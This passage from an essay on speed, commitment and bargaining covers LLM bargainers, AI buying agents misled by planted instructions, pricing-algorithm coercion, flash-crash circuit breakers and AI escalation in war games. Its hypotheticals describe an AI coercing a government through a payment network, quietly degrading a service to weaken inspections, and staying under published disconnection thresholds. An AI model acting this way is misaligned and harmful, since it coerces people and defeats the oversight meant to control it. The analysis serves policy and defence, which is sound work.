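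### GPT-5.4 as a bargainer

As first player in the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. It did not exploit the advantage that the rules gave it, and it could not have learned to do so from earlier rounds, because Fu and colleagues gave it no memory of them.

The model was less accommodating as a responder. It refused 41 (18%) of the 226 offers below 50 that people made to it. Its counteroffers gave the other player between 58 and 59 points on average, very close to the 60 given by the calculation from the end. But this left the model with about 42 points, worth less than 17 after the delay. In 40 of the 41 cases, it had turned down an offer worth more than that.

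GPT-5.4 therefore did not act like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, which give in whenever refusing would leave them worse off. It may have learned human ideas of fairness in training, or it may have failed to work out how much it would lose from the delay. A habit of fairness could persist as models improve, but a mistake in arithmetic would probably disappear, and later models would then accept offers that GPT-5.4 refuses.

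Nobody threatened GPT-5.4 in this game, and it gained or lost nothing by its choices. Other models may also behave quite differently. Fu and colleagues cite Affonso (2026), who compared 25 models on many standard games and found wide variation between model families. They also cite Sinha and colleagues (2026), who found that the language of the prompt alone could shift a model's opening offers. In a third study they cite, by Chen and Huang (2026), people negotiated wholesale prices with language models acting as suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people, but the models obtained higher prices when the two sides could exchange only structured offers and the human retailers bore the risk of unsold stock. The models' success depended at least as much on the rules of the negotiation as on any general skill at bargaining.

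### The first offer in a market of AI agents

The clearest advantage for speed comes from a simulated market with no human participants. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy on behalf of customers from other AI agents that represented restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent searches, asks the businesses questions, receives their proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

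Buying agents took the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. In that case, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

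Their summary describes this as an advantage of response speed over quality. That claim goes beyond the data, because the ratio compares first proposals with third ones and doesn't measure how often an agent took a quick, bad offer over a slow, good one. In a companion test of search rankings, the businesses were identical except for their place in the list. If the proposals were also alike, a customer lost nothing when the agent took the first.

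Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives better evidence that haste does harm. When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more time. They suspect that with a longer list, the earliest proposals are more likely to come from unsuitable businesses, and the agents accept them anyway.

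Taking the first offer is different from yielding to a commitment. A restaurant that answers first wins the sale because the buying agent stops looking. The restaurant has made no commitment or threat. It could still cut its price, and the customer would lose little by waiting for two more proposals. A responder who yields to a commitment may have looked at every alternative and found them all worse. The customer could tell the agent to compare at least three proposals before paying, but comparing options would not stop a shutdown that was already set to run.

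A fast AI could still use this weakness against a slow institution that delegated its work to such an agent. If a ministry let the agent buy its software, an AI supplier that answered within a second might win contract after contract without making any demands. Over time, the supplier could gain control of services that the ministry couldn't easily replace, and it could then use that control to make threats.

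In a further test, some agents also believed false claims that businesses added to their descriptions. One business announced an emergency, said that a rival had closed after an outbreak of E. coli, and told agents not to contact the rival. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A false emergency and a bluffed commitment both depend on the reader not checking them. An agent that believed a false emergency would probably also believe a bluff, and if it were acting for a ministry, it could concede to an AI that had made no real commitment.

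All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may be more patient. The agents in the market also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. People in both the Osaka and the envelope experiments changed their behaviour within ten rounds, and a buying agent with a record of its past bargains might learn to wait.

### Testing speed and commitment together

Very little was at stake in any of these experiments. Students in Huck and Müller's main sessions earned about 25 marks, and participants in Osaka earned about 2,300 yen each, including a show-up fee. The buying agents spent simulated dollars. A responder who gives up a mark and a half to punish a stranger might behave differently if refusing meant a country couldn't pay its pensions. A larger loss is a stronger reason to accept, but it may also make people angrier, and ministers have to answer to voters who are angry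 too.

Only Huck and Müller's first movers could bind themselves, and an experimenter guaranteed that they had, so none had to prove it to a sceptical opponent. To measure the effect of the opponent's pace, Ferraz and Houf relied on differences in how quickly people and programs happened to click, rather than assigning some participants to a fast opponent and others to a slow one.

A better test could start with the game of chicken. A program would throw out its steering wheel in full view, and a person would then have a minute to decide whether to swerve. The program would commit ten milliseconds after the start in some games and twenty seconds after in others. If people swerved equally often in both, the program's speed would have given it no advantage beyond letting it move first. The experimenters could then keep the program's timing fixed and cut the person's minute to five seconds,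 to see whether a short deadline makes more people swerve or only causes more crashes. They could also let some programs keep a hidden spare wheel and charge people a small fee to look for it. The results would show whether people check a machine's commitment before they give in, and how much time they need to check it.

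## Fast pricing algorithms and their slower rivals

Online retailers already compete at very different speeds. Some can change a price several times an hour, others only once a week, and real money depends on how they respond to each other. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices from five large American retailers for almost eighteen months. Their data come closer than any laboratory game to showing how a fast automated party deals with slower ones.

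### Five retailers and their allergy pills

The retailers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which Brown and MacKay call A to E without saying which is which. The products were seven brands of over-the-counter allergy medicine that all five sold, such as Claritin and Zyrtec. The data run from April 2018 to October 2019 and contain about 3.6 million prices. The last column of the table compares identical packages offered at the same time.

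| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, before dawn | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2.4% | 33% higher |

To test whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it didn't. In the three days after D changed a price, A made about 0.8 more changes to its own price for the same product than it otherwise would have, and B made about 0.3 more, increases of 13% and 34% over their usual rates. The reaction took 48 to 72 hours to show up, although both retailers could have repriced within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the retailers needed time to collect and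 process their rivals' prices.

The faster retailers also charged less, but that doesn't prove speed was the reason. For example, shipping might cost D and E more. Brown and MacKay checked this by comparing packages that differ only in the number of tablets per bottle, and concluded that shipping and distribution explain little of the gap. Differences between the retailers' customers are harder to rule out.

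They therefore fitted a model of the five retailers to the observed prices, then calculated what each would charge if all five set their prices at the same moment. By this estimate, the differences in speed raised the average prices customers paid by 5.2% and total profits by 9.6%. A's profit rose by 22%, while the profits of the slow retailers, D and E, rose by about 4%.

The 5.2% depends on rough assumptions. Brown and MacKay had no sales figures and estimated market shares from Google searches. They also assumed that the fast retailers reply before the slow ones have sold much, although the replies they observed took up to three days out of seven. The true effect may well be smaller.

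### Why the slower shop charges more

An example in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows how a difference in pricing speed can raise both competitors' prices. Two shops with no costs sell competing medicines. Each sells 100 − 7.5p + 5r packets a day, where p is its own price in dollars and r is its rival's. If they set their prices at the same time, each charges $10, sells 75 packets a day and earns $750.

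Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a day, while the other can reply within seconds. If the slow shop charged $11 and its rival stayed at $10, the slow shop would earn about $743, so raising its price would be a mistake. But the fast shop's most profitable reply to any price p is (20 + p)/3, so it would respond to $11 by charging $10.33, and the slow shop would earn $761. Cutting its price also becomes less attractive to the slow shop, because the fast shop would cut its own price too.

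The slow shop does best by charging $11.43. The fast shop replies with $10.48, takes some of the slow shop's customers and earns $823, while the slow shop earns $762. The slow shop knows that its rival will undercut it but will also partly match any price increase, and the fast shop gains because the slow shop can rely on that response.

Speed therefore lets the fast shop move second, which price-setting firms prefer. The fast shop commits to a response rule, a kind of conditional commitment. Its software applies a formula to whatever price the slow shop sets, and the formula stays the same from one price to the next. In the 2023 model, it makes no difference whether the fast shop leaves a formula running or makes a fresh decision each time, because the best formula is its most profitable reply to each price.

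The slow shop also has a reason to stay slow. If it matched its rival's speed and both made fresh decisions each time, prices would return to $10. The slow shop would lose $12 a day and the fast shop $73. This might help explain why large retailers still reprice once a week, although Brown and MacKay also mention old computer systems, marketing and the difficulty of managing stock.

When both shops are fast, prices can stay high if each leaves a pricing formula running. In another of Brown and MacKay's examples, each shop charges $10 plus a third of its rival's price. Both end up charging $15, the price a cartel would choose, though they have no agreement and neither shop's rule looks like a threat.

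Two pricing formulas can also conflict. Brown and MacKay mention a bookseller on Amazon that set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. No pair of prices above zero satisfies both rules, so the two commitments were strictly incompatible. Each round of adjustments raised the prices by about 27%, and the book, which was about flies, reached nearly $24 million. At that rate, a price that started at $100 would reach $24 million in about 52 rounds. Either seller could end the spiral by entering a new price, so the conflict did little harm.

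Evidence from petrol stations supports the idea that pricing technology affects prices, but the effect of unequal speed is less clear. Brown and MacKay cite Byrne and colleagues (2025), who studied a market where a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly seeing and responding to its rivals' prices, and found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that German stations with a single competitor charged more only once both stations had adopted better pricing technology. That looks more like two fast sellers learning to accommodate each other than a fast seller profiting from a slow one.

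### A rule that makes obedience pay

So far the fast shop has only chosen its most profitable response to the slow shop's price. The 2025 paper shows that it can earn much more if it keeps to one rule while the slow shop sets its price many times. The rule contains a target price for each shop. As long as the slow shop charges its target, the fast shop charges its own. If the slow shop charges anything else, the fast shop undercuts it using the earlier formula. Brown and MacKay call the result algorithmic coercion.

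The fast shop picks the two targets that bring it the most profit, subject to one constraint. Let α be the share of each pricing period that remains after the fast shop has replied. If the slow shop reprices every hour and the fast shop every 15 minutes, α is three quarters. For every price that the slow shop might charge instead of its target, the rule must satisfy

profit at the targets ≥ (1 − α) × profit before the reply + α × profit after the reply,

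where all three are the slow shop's profits. In other words, the slow shop must never gain by disobeying.

If the fast shop replies instantly and its rule is permanent, the target prices in the example are $19.30 for the fast shop and $21.50 for the slow one. The slow shop earns $762 at its target price. Cutting its price to $13.10 would earn it $1,287 if the fast shop stayed at $19.30, but the fast shop immediately drops to $11.03, and the slow shop earns only $746. The most the slow shop can earn by departing from its target is the same $762, by charging $11.43.

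| | Fast shop charges | Slow shop charges | Fast shop earns | Slow shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices together | $10.00 | $10.00 | $750 | $750 |
| Fast shop fixes its price first | $11.43 | $10.48 | $762 | $823 |
| Fast shop replies, without a lasting rule | $10.48 | $11.43 | $823 | $762 |
| Fast shop replies under a lasting rule | $19.30 | $21.50 | $1,210 | $762 |
| The shops form a cartel | $20.00 | $20.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

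Speed or commitment alone does little for the fast shop, but together they raise its profit by 61%, to more than half of what the two shops would earn as a cartel. The fast shop pushes the slow shop's price above the cartel level so that more customers come to the fast shop. Those customers are worse off than if the two shops had openly conspired. In the abstract of the latest revision, Brown and MacKay report the same main results and describe the algorithm as a "persistent rule".

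Most threats need a commitment to make the punishment credible, but here the fast shop needs one to make its promise of restraint credible. Undercutting a disobedient rival is already its most profitable reply, so the threat to do so is a warning in Parfit's sense and is credible without a commitment. But once the slow shop has raised its price to $21.50, the fast shop could cut its own to $13.83 and earn about $1,435 that day instead of $1,210, leaving the slow shop with about $170. If the slow shop expected this, it would never charge $21.50. The lasting rule assures it that the fast shop won't make this cut as long as the slow shop obeys.

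A harsher rule would also require the fast shop to commit to its punishment. Brown and MacKay consider a fast shop that gives its product away whenever its rival disobeys. Doing so hurts both shops, but the threat lets the fast shop push prices higher still. A milder rule, under which the fast shop matches its rival's price, leads both shops to the cartel price of $20 if the fast shop responds instantly.

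### How long the rule has to last

Brown and MacKay measure the strength of the commitment as the chance that the rule will still be in force when the slow shop next sets its price, multiplied by how much the fast shop values the next period's profit compared with this one's. The fast shop earns the $1,210 in the table if the product is 1, and $823 if it is 0.

A half-strength commitment is enough for the fast shop to earn more than it would in the cartel. With instant replies and a product of 0.5, the model gives prices of about $15 and $17.50, and the fast shop earns about $1,130. If it cares equally about both periods, a product of 0.5 means that its rule lasts for an average of two of the slow shop's pricing decisions.

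The rule would have to last two hours against a shop that reprices hourly, and two weeks against one that reprices every Sunday. The slower the responder, the longer the fast party has to leave its own rule unchanged. By the same standard, if a government took 26 days over each decision, the rule would have to last 52 days.

The fast shop must also reply quickly. Under a permanent rule, it earns more than half of a cartel's profits only if α is above roughly 0.5. Below about 0.4, the slow shop earns more than the fast one. Retailers A and B answered weekly price changes after two or three days, which gives an α between 0.57 and 0.71. That would be fast enough in this example if they used such rules, but nobody has shown that they do. Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, reports that MacKay said the research hadn't explored which companies use the practice, but that he thought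 it quite possible in several industries, including online retail and petrol.

Adding slow rivals weakens the coercion but does not end it. When the fast firm's pricing rule is permanent and its replies are instant, prices with ten slow rivals instead of one are still on average 18% higher than if all the firms set prices at the same time.

A slow shop that thinks ahead could be harder to coerce. In the main model, the slow shop cares only about the current period. Brown and MacKay show that coercion remains an equilibrium when the slow shop also values later profits, but it may no longer be the only one. One possible reason is that the slow shop in the table earns $762 whether or not it obeys, so it can defy the rule every day at no loss, while its defiance cuts the fast shop's earnings from $1,210 to $823. If the slow shop could commit to holding out for better terms, it could ask for a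 good part of the difference.

A human shopkeeper might hold out even without such a plan. In Huck and Müller's experiment, some students gave up two thirds of their payoff to punish a first mover, and the slow shop here could punish its rival without giving up anything. A prudent fast shop would therefore let the slow shop keep some of the gain.

### Steering a rival that doesn't know the rule

So far, the slow shop has known the rule and worked out its best reply. Brown and MacKay also simulated a slow shop that knows nothing about the rule and may not realise it has a rival. It tries two prices, sees which earned more, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises its profit. When two shops that learn this way set their prices at the same time, both end up at $10.

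The fast shop uses a simpler rule against this learner, because a sudden jump in the fast shop's price could disrupt the learner's search. When it can reply instantly, the fast shop always charges about 92% of the slow shop's price. If the slow shop cuts its price by a dollar, the fast shop cuts by 92 cents, so few customers switch. If the slow shop raises its price by a dollar, it loses fewer than three packets a day instead of seven and a half, so its customers seem not to care much about price.

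The slow shop's price rises to $17.33 and the fast shop's to $16. The fast shop earns about $1,067, still more than half of a cartel's profits, and the slow shop earns about $867. The learner does better than the informed rival did because this rule gives the fast shop less control.

In one simulation, where the fast shop replied after 30% of each period, prices settled after about 20 periods. For every reply speed Brown and MacKay tried, prices settled in fewer than ten periods on average when the learner used a suitable step size. Random swings in demand made prices move less steadily, but they still settled at the same level on average. For a shop that reprices once a week, ten periods is ten weeks.

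The fast shop never has to make this commitment credible, because the learning shop has no beliefs about its rival. The rule affects the learning shop only through its profits. The fast shop does need many repetitions, and in the simulations it also knew from the start how customers respond to prices.

### How far this carries over to governments

The simple version, in which the fast party only responds, could plausibly occur in politics too. Suppose a government sets a tax on data centres once a year, and an AI can move its work abroad overnight. Ministers who can see that a high tax would drive it away will set a lower one, so the AI gets better terms without making a demand or committing itself to anything.

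The learning simulations suggest that an AI running a public service could let it get slightly worse each time officials tightened their inspections, and improve it each time they relaxed them. Officials who judged inspections only by the number of complaints might conclude, without ever receiving a threat, that inspecting less works better. They could protect themselves by occasionally changing the inspections at random and by checking the service's internal records, though a shop has no such access to its rival's software.

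The payment network example is much less like retail. Prices are public, so a slow shop can see exactly what its rival did and try another price next time. A bad guess loses the shop a day's profit at most. A government can't learn an AI's rule by trial and error, because a wrong guess could lead the AI to destroy the payment network. The AI also can't build up a record of restraint if the dispute happens only once.

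The slow shop also has a good fallback. Whatever rule its rival adopts in the main example, it can charge $11.43 and earn a little more than it did before its rival had any algorithm, at its customers' expense. A government that refuses the AI loses a network it already had, so the AI can threaten it with far worse than the fast shop can threaten its rival. But unlike the fast shop, the AI has to convince its target that it would carry out a threat that also harms itself.

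*Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) discusses a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of manipulating other shops' pricing algorithms into raising their prices. According to the complaint, Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether competitors would follow a price increase. In September 2024, Amazon lost its motion to dismiss the claim, so the case could continue, but the ruling didn't settle whether the accusation is true. If it is true, the shops with automatic rules lost control because their rules made them easy to predict.

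The law doesn't fit this kind of harm very well. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that regulators have concentrated on collusion, while a single firm with a better algorithm can raise prices without an agreement. Brown and MacKay suggest that policymakers could ban algorithms from using rivals' prices, or limit how often firms may change their own prices. Austria and Australia have regulated how often petrol prices can change.

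Whoever sets such limits may have its own interests. In the 2025 model, an online marketplace that values its customers' benefit as much as its sellers' profits allows no seller an advantage in speed or commitment. A marketplace that sells its own products and cares only about the profit from them gives itself as much of both advantages as it can. In the payment network example, the government is the slow party and also writes the rules, but those rules restrain the AI only while someone can still enforce them.

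## How slow institutions bind themselves in advance

A government that needs 26 days to answer an AI's demand can still respond at once if it chose its response years earlier. Stock exchanges already work this way. Nobody at an exchange can follow trades that take a few thousandths of a second, so managers set rules in advance for when to stop trading, and computers apply them before anyone could call a meeting.

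### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American markets, investigated it together. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is their official account, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

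At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while the company's last sale of that many contracts, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

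High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Over about 15 seconds, they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

The fund company had in effect made a premature commitment. Its rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. That assumption was false that afternoon, and the program kept selling as the price fell.

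At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had programmed this pause beforehand to interrupt runs of falling prices. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program went on selling until about 2:51. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then gained 6.4% in 23 minutes.

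No official could have decided on the pause in time. The regulators thought it gave traders a chance to reassess and algorithms a chance to reset. However, a single event can't show what prices would have done without the pause, since buyers might have returned anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

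Kirilenko and colleagues examined how trading speed affected the crash. High-frequency traders held only 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded E-minis that day, but accounted for 29% of the volume. They often took the last contracts available at a good price, so slower traders had to pay a worse one. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that this made the crash worse but did not cause it. They recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction, so that traders can't gain by trading first when the market reopens.

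### When everyone pauses separately

Automatic pauses did harm in the market for individual shares that afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but because prices were falling almost everywhere, many systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms then left the market altogether.

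Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected to be used. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The Chicago exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together. A firm that paused on its own withdrew its offers to buy but did not stop other people's orders to sell. Banks in the payment network example could make the same mistake if each programmed its systems to disconnect from the network when the AI behaved strangely. Each would protect itself, but if they all disconnected at once, they would shut down payments without the AI having to do anything. The banks would need a joint plan for disconnecting and reconnecting.

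### Trading halts since the crash

In 2010, the United States also had rules for halting the whole stock market, but the flash crash didn't trigger them. According to the SEC, the thresholds until February 2013 were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. *Stock market circuit breakers* explains today's thresholds, which are lower and use the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. Trading in an individual share stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds.

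The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The New York Stock Exchange describes these halts in a filing in the Federal Register (2021). On 16 March, the index reached the threshold one second after the market opened. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to halt the related futures by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded.

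A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and the New York exchange cited the conclusion when it applied to make the rule permanent. The halts gave traders time to think but didn't change the bad news they were reacting to, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. On 16 March it ended 12% down.

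A similar pause would be harder to use against an AI that threatened a payment network. A stock market can close for 15 minutes without much damage, but few countries could go without payments for the 26 days the government needs. The government could cut the AI off automatically only if it had another way to run the network, or a backup that could last that long.

### Making tiny differences in speed worthless

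Exchanges can also change their rules so that traders gain less from being fast. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $10.00 each when public news makes them worth $10.10. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while several traders try to accept it. If a trader's message arrives first, even by a millionth of a second, that trader gains $10. Traders therefore spend heavily on faster equipment, although they all have the same news.

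Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval, such as a second (or a tenth of a second in the journal version), and then carry out all the trades at a single price. In the example, the dealer would have until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If the dealer was too slow, the traders would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards $10.10 and leave them little profit.

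If trades happened in periodic auctions, a trader who is a millisecond faster than everyone else would benefit only from news that arrived in the last millisecond before an auction. That is 1% of the time with auctions every tenth of a second, and 0.1% with auctions every second. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predict that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, because the market would hold more orders at each price.

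A public body could treat commitments in the same way, by counting all those it received in the same month as simultaneous. An AI that registered its demand in the first second would then have no priority over a government that registered on the last day. This rule would remove the first mover's advantage, but unlike the delay protocol for AI bargainers, it wouldn't let the later party withdraw, so incompatible commitments would remain. An auction can reconcile conflicting bids because a trader who bids too little doesn't buy, but two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels will crash even if their commitments count as simultaneous.

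### Retaliation that nobody knows about

A trading halt, such as the five-second pause that stopped the fund company's program, works whether or not anyone expects it. But a threat of retaliation deters only attackers who know about it beforehand. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but an American general orders an attack before the Soviets have announced the machine.

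In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). If the leadership had activated it in a crisis, officers in a deep bunker would have watched for signs that nuclear weapons had hit the country and that their commanders were dead. The officers could then have launched rockets that would have flown over the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the system they built left the final decision to the officers.

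The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter the United States. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said it was meant to restrain his own country's leaders. A leader who feared that an attack would destroy his missiles had to decide within minutes whether to launch them, perhaps on a false alarm. If he knew retaliation would follow anyway, he could wait and find out whether the warning was real.

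Slow institutions have a reason to bind themselves in advance even if nobody else learns of it. Ministers who know that a backup payment system will start automatically don't have to answer an AI's demand within the hour, and can use the time to find out whether the AI is bluffing. If the AI also knows about the backup, it has less reason to make the demand.

Fully automatic retaliation is probably not the main nuclear danger from AI. According to a paper by RAND, an American research institute, summarised in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the greater concern is that AI could encourage people to take catastrophic risks. James Johnson argues that even AI tools that only advise commanders would be destabilising, because they would replace human empathy and intuition.

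### A war game with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game about a conventional conflict in which the players had AI and autonomous weapons and could choose how far those systems acted on their own. Some players used these settings to signal their resolve. Like a driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, a commander who lets a weapon fire without further orders gives up a chance to hold back.

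The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to de-escalate. The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, possibly because attacking them would kill people and make it harder for the government that sent them not to respond.

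The study, which RAND describes as exploratory, draws on a single game, so it can't show how often fast weapons cause escalation or whether slower ones would have led to the same result. The machines also belonged to the two sides and made no demands of their own, unlike an AI that demands power stations.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the think tank CSIS ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the games varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. In a similar trial, researchers could tell only some players that the rival's retaliation was automatic, then compare how often each group attacked. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed states and acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that even the causes of escalation by AI players remain unclear.

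### Letting an AI carry out the promise

A government could try to make its own threat credible by giving control of it to an AI. Suppose it announces that a ministry system will cut the power to the hostile AI's data centres as soon as the payment network fails. The hostile AI can then no longer count on ministers losing their nerve. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), warn that this kind of promise may be credible only because people can no longer intervene.

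If a faulty software update brought down the network, the ministry's system might cut the power anyway. The hostile AI might have its own automatic response to a power cut, and the two systems could then do serious damage before anyone found the faulty update. Giving ministers a veto would prevent this, but the hostile AI could then again act on the chance that they would use it.

A government can avoid much of this difficulty by automating only steps that people can later reverse. Exchanges, for example, can reopen after a halt and cancel absurd trades. Suppose that cutting the AI off from the network for a day, while engineers run the network themselves, would cost $100 million, and would prevent a loss of $30 billion if the AI really was trying to seize control. The automatic rule would then be worth having if more than one alarm in 300 was real. A government could not accept so many false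 alarms if the automatic response were itself a catastrophe, such as a nuclear strike, which nobody can reverse.

Reversible steps, such as disconnecting an AI for a day, are also easier to follow through on, because officials don't have to accept a disaster to carry them out. But they deter an opponent less. An AI that expects to be reconnected may try again, so the government would need to use the day to find out how it got in.

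### Whether institutions keep to their rules

China tried its own market-wide halts in January 2016 and gave them up in the first week of trading. The halts applied to large rises as well as falls (BOFIT, 2016).

| | First halt, 15 minutes | Second halt, 15 minutes | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 2013 | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | None | 7% |

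On 7 January, the rule closed the Chinese market less than half an hour after it opened, for the second time that week. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quoted analysts who said the thresholds were too low and too close together. Once prices had fallen 5%, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before a further two-point fall closed the market. The rule was meant to calm people but could therefore make them hurry to sell, although researchers disagree about whether this happened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had done more harm than good.

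An AI could react to a published threshold in the same way. If a government announced that it would disconnect any AI that took over three parts of the payment network, the AI might take over two and wait, perhaps while preparing to take over all the rest simultaneously. Keeping the exact threshold secret would make this harder. The rule would still work, because the government could disconnect the AI whether or not the rule deterred it.

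The Chinese regulator was probably right to drop a bad rule, but a rule that its maker can drop in an evening is a weak commitment. American exchanges normally can't change their rules that quickly, because they have to file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment before deciding. This slow process makes the rules more credible, but it also made the old thresholds harder to correct, and they stayed in force for almost three years after the flash crash.

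The American authorities reduced the risk by adopting new rules for a limited period. Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses for large companies' shares. In 2012 it approved today's market-wide thresholds as a trial, which the exchanges kept extending until the New York exchange applied to make the thresholds permanent in 2021. An expiry date limits the damage from a premature commitment because a bad rule ends unless someone renews it, but a patient opponent who knows the date also knows how long to wait.

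Companies can find it even easier to change their own rules. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone can lose its position to rivals that carry on.

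Anthropic's pledge had become hard to keep, which is when a commitment is supposed to matter. But nobody outside the company could enforce it, so Anthropic could release itself. A law that required all the leading companies to pause under the same conditions would be easier to follow, because no company would lose ground to the others by obeying it. The law would also have to cover companies abroad, or countries would face the same pressure not to fall behind one another.

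An AI trying to predict whether a government would keep a law against concessions could study cases like these. If parliament could repeal the law in an afternoon, the AI might expect it to do so when the payment network was about to fail. If repeal required two votes at least three months apart, ministers couldn't give in before a thirty-day deadline. The AI could set a four-month deadline instead, but it would then have to keep its shutdown mechanism working that long while the government's engineers looked for a way to disable it.
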